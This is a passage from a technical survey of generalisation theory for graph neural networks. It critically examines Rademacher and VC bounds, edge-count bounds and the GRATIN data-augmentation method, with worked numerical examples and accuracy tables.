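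Oono and Suzuki's bound on the test error therefore includes the training error, which falls as components are added, provided that each new component points at least roughly in the direction that reduces the loss. They also prove that a class rich enough to satisfy this condition for every possible direction has a complexity that does not shrink as the graph grows. The bound is therefore useful only if the condition happens to hold on the data.

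On CiteSeer, another citation network, the measured directions met the condition until the network had about 40 components, and training and test losses kept falling during that time. The best boosted network reached 82.3% accuracy on Cora, compared with 81.5% for a GCN, and 73.1% on CiteSeer, compared with 70.3%. These results support the predicted effect of depth, although accuracy does not measure how close the bound is to the true error.

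The analysis covers linear aggregation, which applies the activation function only after the rounds of message passing. If ReLU follows every round, the bound gains a factor of 2 per round and no longer reflects how individual parts shrink.

### The VC dimension of a graph convolutional network

*Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (Esser, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar, 2021) compares the transductive Rademacher complexity with the VC dimension for ordinary GCNs. It bounds the VC dimension by the smaller of the filter's rank and the width of the last hidden layer.

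The part about width is wrong if training adjusts all the layers, because even a linear network with a single hidden unit can compute any linear function of the aggregated features, and so can label many nodes in every possible way. The part about rank holds, at least up to a constant for the biases, because the last round of aggregation limits the outputs to linear combinations of the filter's columns.

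For typical connected graphs, the filter's rank grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The bound on the gap is then about √(8 · n · ln(em) / m), which is above 1 because n is larger than m. For Cora with 140 labels and a filter of full rank, it is about 30. Degree normalisation often leaves the rank similar, so the VC bound does not reflect any benefit from normalising.

### A bound that contains the features and the graph together

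Esser and colleagues' transductive bound limits the weights and the biases, the constants that each layer adds. Let s be the largest row sum of the filter S, ω the largest permitted row sum of a weight matrix, κ the limit on the biases, and a = 2C_φωs. For L layers,

R_tr(F) ≤ 2C_φκ · (n²/(mu)) · (1 + a + … + a^(L−1)) + c · a^L · ‖SX‖ · √(ln n)

Here c is a constant and ‖SX‖ is the length of the longest column of the aggregated features. For a filter that adds up neighbours' features, s is the maximum degree plus 1, so the bound grows as the maximum degree to the power L. With the degree normalisation of GCNs, s is 1 if all nodes have the same degree. Otherwise, s is of the order of the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest degrees.

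The term ‖SX‖ depends on how the graph and the features fit together, as does the norm ‖P_t X‖ in Oono and Suzuki's bound. Verma and Zhang's stability bound, by contrast, depends on the graph only through the filter's largest eigenvalue. A review by Ayday and colleagues still presents Esser and colleagues' bound as the standard one for predictions on nodes, though the two papers share an author.

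The bound's numerical value is of little use. The ratio n²/(mu) is never below 4, and for Cora with 140 labels it is about 20. If C_φ and κ are 1, the first term alone is at least 8, although a class with outputs between −1 and 1 cannot have a complexity above 2. This term also does not shrink when the graph grows and the share of labelled nodes stays the same. The second term does not contain m. Only the two additional terms from El-Yaniv and Pechyony's theorem fall to zero as the numbers of labelled and unlabelled nodes both grow.

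Esser and colleagues acknowledge that their bound takes values above 1, and they attribute this partly to the constants in the general theorem. They therefore ask whether the bound at least predicts the right trends.

### Predicted trends on random graphs

Predictions require a model of the data. The graph comes from a stochastic block model with two communities, in which two nodes in the same community are more likely to share an edge. The features come from two bell-shaped clusters, and the alignment measures how closely these clusters match the communities.

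The bound rises with the alignment, which Esser and colleagues call counterintuitive. A small calculation makes it plausible. Suppose that 80% of a node's neighbours belong to its own community, and that the features average +1 in one cluster and −1 in the other. With full alignment, each cluster is one community, so averaging over the neighbours of a node in the first community gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With no alignment, half of each community comes from each cluster, so the average is 0. The aggregated features are then mostly small noise, and a network with limited weights has little ability to fit labels with them, including random labels.

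A larger gap does not make alignment harmful, because aligned features also help the network fit the true labels, and the bound on the test error includes the training loss.

Esser and colleagues then trained GCNs on block-model graphs, with 500 nodes and 100 labels by default, and on Cora. They averaged over five random initialisations and compared the measured generalisation error with the shape of the bound:

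| Change | Predicted by the bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| More alignment (block model) | Error rises | Rose with a similar slope |
| More nodes | Little change with normalisation | Stayed mostly the same on both datasets |
| More labelled nodes | Falls, then levels off | Fell sharply, then levelled off on both |
| More layers | Grows exponentially | Rose clearly over the first three layers, then more slowly |

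Nobody knows the true alignment in Cora, so they added noise to its features instead and saw similar behaviour.

They also tested residual connections, which mix a node's original features back into every layer with weight α. Both the bound and the measured errors were lower for larger α. The bound matches the measurements less well on depth, where it changes in the right direction but at the wrong rate. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable, because the measured loss levels off while the product over layers in the bound keeps growing.

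This is moderate evidence that the bound can guide design choices. We can compare only the bound's shape with the data, so several other formulas that rise and fall in the same places would also have passed the test. The prediction about alignment is the most convincing, because it does not follow from the VC bound and most people would have guessed the opposite.

### Counting edges

In *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that the bound should include the number of edges a network uses. Edges make the vectors of neighbouring nodes more similar, which in their view makes the training labels easier to fit and encourages the network to rely on patterns specific to the training graph.

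For a GCN with two layers, they count the effective edges η, the non-zero entries of the normalised filter. With feature vectors of length at most B_x, weight matrices with spectral norms of at most R₁ and R₂, and a loss with Lipschitz constant c, their theorem is

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2c · R₁ · R₂ · B_x · η / √m + √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

Cora has two entries for each of its 5,429 edges and one for each node, so η is 13,566. With 140 labels and all limits equal to 1, the complexity term is about 2,290.

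The complexity that Wang and colleagues call transductive uses signs of +1 or −1 and applies them only to labelled nodes. Their bound uses the theorem for independent samples, so the number of labelled nodes replaces the number of training graphs, as in Lv's bound. The confidence term again contains n where it should contain m.

The dependence on η arises because the proof replaces the square of the filter's spectral norm, which the paper itself puts at 1 for a GCN, with the much larger number η. The proof also counts only m feature vectors, although the matrix contains n. If we correct the count and leave the spectral norm at 1, the complexity term for Cora is 2√n/m, or about 0.74, and does not depend on the number of edges.

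Adding edges can lower the complexity while raising the theorem's complexity term. If every paper in Cora cited every other, η would be about 7.3 million and the theorem's term would be above 1 million. But the normalised filter would give all nodes the same average, so the class would contain only constant functions. With outputs between −1 and 1 and 140 labels, the actual complexity of the class would be at most 0.07.

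The paper extends the theorem to graph attention networks, which learn how much weight each neighbour gets, and to graph transformers, which can give weight to any node. Here η counts only attention weights above a threshold τ. For a two-layer attention network, the complexity term contains √(η₁η₂/m), with one count for each layer. The proof treats the attention weights as fixed when it averages over the random signs, even though they are learned in training. It also drops the weights below τ without adding the resulting error to the bound.

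Wang and colleagues tested the predicted trend by varying the number of participating edges for all three architectures on three datasets and recording the absolute difference between training and test error. The difference grew with the number of edges in most settings, which supports a link between the number of edges and overfitting on these graphs. The results cannot confirm the numerical value the formula gives, and they leave open whether using fewer edges lowers the test error or only raises the training error.

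### A penalty on edges between classes

An edge count is unsuitable for gradient descent because it jumps whenever a weight reaches zero, so Wang and colleagues use structural entropy as a smooth substitute. For each predicted class, they multiply the share of all aggregation weight that connects it to other classes by −ln of the class's share of the total weight, and they sum these products to get the penalty. In a GCN, a trainable mask on the edges lets training reduce individual weights.

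With two equally large classes and 20% of the edge weight between them, the penalty is 0.2 · ln 2, or about 0.14. If all the weight is within the classes, the penalty is 0, no matter how many edges there are. The penalty therefore comes only from edges between classes, while η treats all edges alike.

The penalty was tested on seven graphs: three of citations, two of co-authors and two of products that customers buy together. It raised accuracy in all 21 combinations of dataset and architecture. The table shows the gain over the same architecture without the penalty, and how often the penalty beat all five competing regularisation methods.

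| Architecture | Gain in accuracy, in points | Datasets with the best result |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.32 to 4.07 | 4 of 7 |
| Graph attention network | 0.45 to 1.94 | 6 of 7 |
| Graph transformer | 1.42 to 4.49 | 4 of 7 |

Some gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The GCN gained most on a network of computer products, where the standard deviation of its accuracy was 3.4 points without the penalty and 2.6 with it.

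These accuracies show how well the regulariser works, but they don't test the bound. The method could work just as well if the theorem were false, since messages from nodes of another class can mislead a network for reasons unrelated to its capacity to fit random labels. The additional experiments point to this explanation. During training, the penalty reduced both the number of effective edges and the share of weight between classes. When Wang and colleagues removed the class information and kept a general entropy penalty on the graph, accuracy fell. A penalty coefficient above about 0.6 to 0.7 also lowered accuracy on most datasets.

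## Data augmentation and the complexity of the loss class

The edge penalty in *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* adds a term to the training loss, whereas data augmentation adds altered or invented examples to the training data. For example, a chemist might delete a random bond from each training molecule and keep the label. Abbahaddou and colleagues used Rademacher complexity to analyse how augmentation affects the expected loss, and they designed a method called GRATIN based on the result.

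### New readout vectors from a Gaussian mixture

GRATIN does not create new graphs. It creates new readout vectors, which are the input to the final layer of a GNN:

1. Train a GNN on the training graphs in the usual way.
2. Pass every training graph through the message-passing layers and the readout, and store the resulting vector.
3. For each class, fit a Gaussian mixture to the stored vectors. This is a probability distribution made of several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and weight.
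4. Draw new vectors from the mixtures, one for each training graph, and label them with the class of the mixture they came from.
5. Retrain the final layer on the original and new vectors together, and leave the message-passing layers alone.

A new molecule then goes through the message-passing layers from step 1 and the final layer from step 5. The number of clouds per class ranged from 2 to 50, depending on the dataset and architecture.

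Using vectors makes it easier to measure how far an altered graph is from the original, because two vectors can simply be subtracted. Comparing the graphs directly requires matching up their nodes first, which takes a lot of computation. Fitting the mixtures and drawing the vectors took between 0.5 and 3.3 seconds on three datasets, while GeoMix, which blends pairs of graphs, took between 74 seconds and 39 minutes.

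### The loss class with and without augmentation

Most of the bounds in earlier sections start from the hypothesis class F and use the contraction lemma to reach the loss class. Abbahaddou and colleagues work with the loss class directly:

R(loss) = average over σ of [ supremum over the weights of |(1/m) · (σ₁ℓ₁ + … + σₘℓₘ)| ]

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training graph i with its true label. To get R(augmented loss), we replace ℓᵢ with the average loss over all altered versions of graph i that the augmentation can produce.

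Data augmentation does not change the number of training graphs m in the bound. If a chemist makes ten altered versions of each of 1,000 molecules, m is still 1,000, because versions of the same molecule are not independent. Any benefit has to come through the complexity of the loss class. Augmentation can raise the complexity when networks with the same loss on every training graph have different losses on the altered versions, and can lower it when networks with different losses on the original graphs have the same average loss over each graph's altered versions.

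### A bound on excess risk

Let f_aug be the network with the lowest augmented training loss and f* the network in the class with the lowest expected loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, the theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss of f_aug − expected loss of f* ≤ 2 · R(augmented loss) + 5 · √(2 ln(4/δ)/m) + 2 · K · D

K is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which limits how much the loss changes when the graph changes. D is the expected distance between a graph and its altered version.

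The left side is the excess risk, which is the difference between the expected losses of f_aug and f*. Abbahaddou and colleagues call it the generalisation error, but it differs from the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a single network's expected and training losses. If f_aug has a training loss of 0.02 and an expected loss of 0.15, its generalisation gap is 0.13. If f* has an expected loss of 0.11, the excess risk is 0.04.

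Excess risk is the estimation error that Ayday and colleagues separate from the inductive bias. Bounding it does not guarantee any particular error rate, because the expected loss of f* is unknown.

The proof goes from the expected loss of f_aug to that of f* in five steps and bounds the difference at each one. Here s = √(2 ln(4/δ)/m).

| From | To | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of f_aug on real graphs | Expected loss of f_aug on altered graphs | K · D |
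| Expected loss of f_aug on altered graphs | Augmented training loss of f_aug | 2 · R(augmented loss) + 4s |
| Augmented training loss of f_aug | Augmented training loss of f* | 0 |
| Augmented training loss of f* | Expected loss of f* on altered graphs | s |
| Expected loss of f* on altered graphs | Expected loss of f* on real graphs | K · D |

The 2R + 4s comes from a version of the usual generalisation theorem. The upper bound of 0 holds because f_aug has the lowest augmented training loss of all networks, including f*. The single s follows from McDiarmid's inequality alone, because f* does not depend on the sample.

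At δ = 0.05, the confidence term 5s is 0.47 for 1,000 training graphs. For all 188 graphs in MUTAG, a dataset of molecules used in the experiments, it is 1.08, so the bound is vacuous even with a complexity of 0 and no distance between original and altered graphs. The experiments trained on only 80% of each dataset, which is about 150 graphs for MUTAG and gives a term of 1.21.

Part of this comes from loose constants. The proof assumes that replacing one graph can change the average loss by up to 2/m, but the change is at most 1/m when the loss is between 0 and 1. With the constants from the earlier derivation of the theorem, the term becomes 4 · √(ln(3/δ)/(2m)), which is 0.18 for 1,000 graphs and 0.47 for 150.

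### What the proof assumes about the augmentation

Two steps in the proof do not hold for GRATIN as Abbahaddou and colleagues use it.

The generalisation theorem requires the augmented loss of one graph to be independent of the other training graphs. Deleting a random bond meets this condition, but augmenting with a Gaussian mixture does not. The mixture is fitted to the vectors of all training graphs in a class, and the message-passing layers that produced those vectors were trained on the same graphs.

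Suppose, as an extreme case, that the mixture places a very narrow cloud on every training vector. The new vectors are then copies of the old ones, and the final layer overfits exactly as it would without augmentation. But every graph in a class now has the same augmented loss, which is the average over that class's mixture. The calculation for graphs of equal colour therefore applies, with two classes in place of p colours. For 1,000 graphs split evenly between the classes, it gives a complexity of at most 0.045, even though the augmentation has not reduced overfitting.

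The other problem comes from bounding the loss. GRATIN trains with cross-entropy, which is unbounded, so Abbahaddou and colleagues propose passing it through an increasing function that maps it to the range from 0 to 1. This preserves the order of losses on a single graph but can change the order of averages. Suppose one network has losses of 0 and 4 on two graphs, and another has 1.5 on both. The second network has the lower average, 1.5 against 2. After the map x/(1 + x), the first has the lower average, 0.4 against 0.6. The network that minimises cross-entropy may therefore not minimise the bounded loss, so the limit of 0 in the table can fail.

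The dependence on the sample is easy to remove in principle. A chemist could use one set of molecules for steps 1 to 3 and a separate set of m molecules to retrain the final layer, so that the message-passing layers and the mixtures would be fixed in advance. The loss in step 5 is half the original loss and half the loss on new vectors, so its complexity is at most half of R(loss) plus half of 0.045. If R(loss) is 0.20, the complexity falls to at most about 0.12. This reduction is provable, but the chemist has to split the training molecules between the two stages, and the distance term remains.

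### The inequality between the two complexities

The theorem comes with a companion inequality:

R(augmented loss) ≤ R(loss) + K · D_max

D_max is the largest expected distance between any training graph and its altered versions. The result holds because, for any choice of weights, augmentation changes the loss on each graph by at most K · D_max, and so changes the agreement with any sequence of signs by at most the same amount.

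This limits how far augmentation can raise the complexity. It does not show that augmentation lowers it, since nothing on the right side is negative. The same argument also works with the two loss classes exchanged, which gives

|R(augmented loss) − R(loss)| ≤ K · D_max

Keeping the altered graphs close to the originals therefore limits how much the complexity can rise or fall. In the example with separate molecules, the complexity could fall by 0.08 only because K · D_max was at least 0.08.

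If R(loss) = 0.20, K = 1, there are 1,000 graphs, and every graph has the same expected distance to its altered versions, substituting the companion inequality into the theorem gives a bound on the excess risk of 0.87 at distance 0, where there is no augmentation. The bound rises to 1.07 at distance 0.05 and 1.27 at distance 0.1.

Abbahaddou and colleagues write that a lower complexity indicates better generalisation, but the guarantee improves only if the training loss does not rise in return. They then argue that a good augmentation should keep the expected distance small. In the doctoral thesis *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, which restates the theorem, Abbahaddou (2025) makes the stronger claim that an augmentation which minimises this distance is guaranteed, with high probability, to decrease both the complexity and the expected loss, provided the new examples are diverse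 enough to make a difference. The theorem does not support this, because a small distance does not guarantee an improvement over ordinary training, though Abbahaddou is right that a large distance removes any such guarantee.

### When averaging does lower the complexity

*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) proves a real reduction for alterations that leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Rotation is an example. If a dataset records the positions of atoms and molecules appear in every orientation equally often, a rotated molecule is as likely as the original. The theorem then gives

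R(average loss over rotations) ≤ R(loss)

where both complexities are averages over all samples. The left side takes the supremum after averaging over rotations. If we take the supremum separately for each rotation and average afterwards, the value can only grow, and because rotated molecules have the same distribution as the originals, the result is R(loss).

The size of the reduction depends on the class. Suppose the loss rises linearly with the inner product of β and a readout vector with 16 entries of similar size, and the augmentation flips the signs of eight of them together, at random. Averaging over the flips cancels these eight entries, so the vectors become shorter by a factor of √2 and the bound BC/√m falls, for example, from 0.20 to 0.14. Renumbering the nodes of a graph gives no reduction for a GNN, because its output is already the same for every numbering.

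Most graph augmentations are not exact in this sense, since molecules with a randomly deleted bond are rarely as common as intact ones. For these, the framework has a theorem of nearly the same form as the one for GRATIN, but its companion inequality contains an additional term:

R(augmented loss) − R(loss) ≤ Δ + K · W

Δ is the change in complexity from averaging, which is never positive. W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of original and altered data, the smallest average distance the examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the magnitude of Δ is larger than K · W, the complexity must fall. GRATIN's inequality has no term corresponding to Δ, so it cannot be used to prove a decrease.

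The Wasserstein distance W also fits GRATIN's design better than the expected distance D. Suppose the readout vectors are single numbers and the training graphs have the values 0, 1 and 2. If a mixture reproduced this distribution perfectly, W would be 0, but D would be about 0.89 because GRATIN draws new vectors independently of any particular graph. Drawing the value 1 every time would lower D to about 0.67, even though it describes the data much worse.

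Abbahaddou and colleagues justify the mixture with a separate bound on D:

D ≤ √2 · (largest possible distance) · (√KL + √2)

where KL is the divergence of the mixture from the training vectors. Even for a perfect fit, with KL = 0, the right side is twice the largest possible distance, and an average distance can never exceed the largest one. For an actual Gaussian mixture the right side is infinite, because the training vectors are isolated points and a continuous distribution gives each of them probability zero. A close fit is a sensible aim, but the reason is that it makes W small.

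### Accuracy with GRATIN

The experiments used two-layer networks of width 32 and ten-fold cross-validation. The architectures were a GCN and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the neighbours' vectors without scaling them by degree. The five competing methods were DropEdge and DropNode, which remove random edges or nodes, and SubMix, G-Mixup and GeoMix, which combine existing graphs. DD is a set of 1,178 protein structures that are larger than those in PROTEINS. The table gives test accuracy.

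| Dataset | Network | No augmentation | GRATIN | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-BINARY | GCN | 73.0% | 71.0% | 74.0% (DropNode) |
| IMDB-BINARY | GIN | 70.3% | 71.7% | 72.5% (SubMix) |
| IMDB-MULTI | GCN | 47.7% | 49.8% | 49.8% (GeoMix) |
| IMDB-MULTI | GIN | 48.5% | 49.2% | 48.1% (SubMix) |
| MUTAG | GCN | 73.9% | 76.1% | 88.8% (G-Mixup) |
| MUTAG | GIN | 83.4% | 88.8% | 87.8% (G-Mixup) |
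| PROTEINS | GCN | 70.0% | 71.0% | 70.1% (DropEdge) |
| PROTEINS | GIN | 69.5% | 71.3% | 70.4% (SubMix) |
| DD | GCN | 69.7% | 71.9% | 70.1% (SubMix) |
| DD | GIN | 68.0% | 68.6% | 69.0% (DropNode) |

GRATIN improved on training without augmentation in nine of ten cases and beat all five competing methods in six. Most gains were between 0.6 and 2.2 points, while the standard deviations of GRATIN's accuracies were between 2 and 7 points. The largest gain, 5.4 points on MUTAG, is about one more molecule classified correctly in each test set of 19. The improvement in nine of ten cases is better evidence than any single gain. In tests with GIN on two larger datasets, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.1% on COLLAB but fell from 51.9% to 51.5% on REDDIT-MULTI-5K, a set of discussion threads.

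Abbahaddou and colleagues also corrupted the training graphs by adding or removing 10% or 20% of the edges. With a GCN, GRATIN had the highest accuracy in all eight combinations of dataset and noise level. This is the paper's most uniform result, but the theorem does not cover it, since the corrupted training graphs no longer come from the same distribution as the test graphs.

None of these experiments measured a Rademacher complexity, a Lipschitz constant or a distance between original and new vectors. The accuracy tables also do not include training accuracy, so we cannot tell whether GRATIN narrowed the generalisation gap or improved the fit in some other way.

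Two of the additional experiments come close to testing the theory. In one, Abbahaddou and colleagues replaced GRATIN with random rewiring, which breaks a share of each graph's edges and reconnects the loose ends so that every node keeps its degree. The share of broken edges directly limits how far the altered graph can be from the original. The researchers take the competitive results as a sign of the theorem's importance, but compared with no augmentation, accuracy rose in six of ten cases and fell in four, and the average change was 0.2 points.

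In the other experiment, they kept the GRATIN procedure but modelled the readout vectors in different ways. The Gaussian mixture did best in most cases. Kernel density estimation, which centres a small distribution on every training vector, did much worse than no augmentation. For the GCN on IMDB-BINARY, its accuracy was 55.9%, against 73.0% without augmentation. Measuring the distances for each model and comparing them with the accuracies would have shown whether the distance term predicts accuracy.

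They explain the differences between architectures with influence functions rather than Rademacher complexity. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the network, how the loss on a test graph would change if training gave slightly more weight to one new vector. The estimated influence was mostly helpful on MUTAG and PROTEINS and close to zero for GIN on DD, where the network's predictions were already so confident that additional examples produced almost no gradient. This matches the 0.6-point gain in the table. The effect depends on the particular trained network, so a complexity measure of the whole class cannot describe it.

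### Related bounds and regularisers

*The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) tries to deal with the dependence on the sample for neural networks in general. It bounds the expected generalisation gap under augmentation using three quantities: the divergence between the original and augmented distributions, the mutual information between the training data and the result of training, and the sensitivity of the loss to the choice of alteration. Mutual information measures how much the trained weights depend on the particular examples, so the bound would reflect the case of the narrow clouds, where the network memorises its training vectors. Because it is only an upper bound, a small value for augmented training does not prove that ordinary training has a larger gap.

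The edge penalty has the same weakness as GRATIN, because the paper that introduced it did not measure the complexity either. Karczewski and colleagues at least compared the bound behind their spectral-norm penalty with measured generalisation gaps.

The missing measurement would take little compute for GRATIN. Step 5 trains only a linear layer on fixed vectors, so the signed-vector calculation from the earlier section on random labels gives an upper bound on the complexity of the scores without augmentation. To estimate the complexity of the augmented loss, a chemist could draw random signs and train the final layer to maximise its agreement with them, with and without the new vectors, under the same weight limit. If the complexity did not fall, the gain in accuracy would need another explanation.
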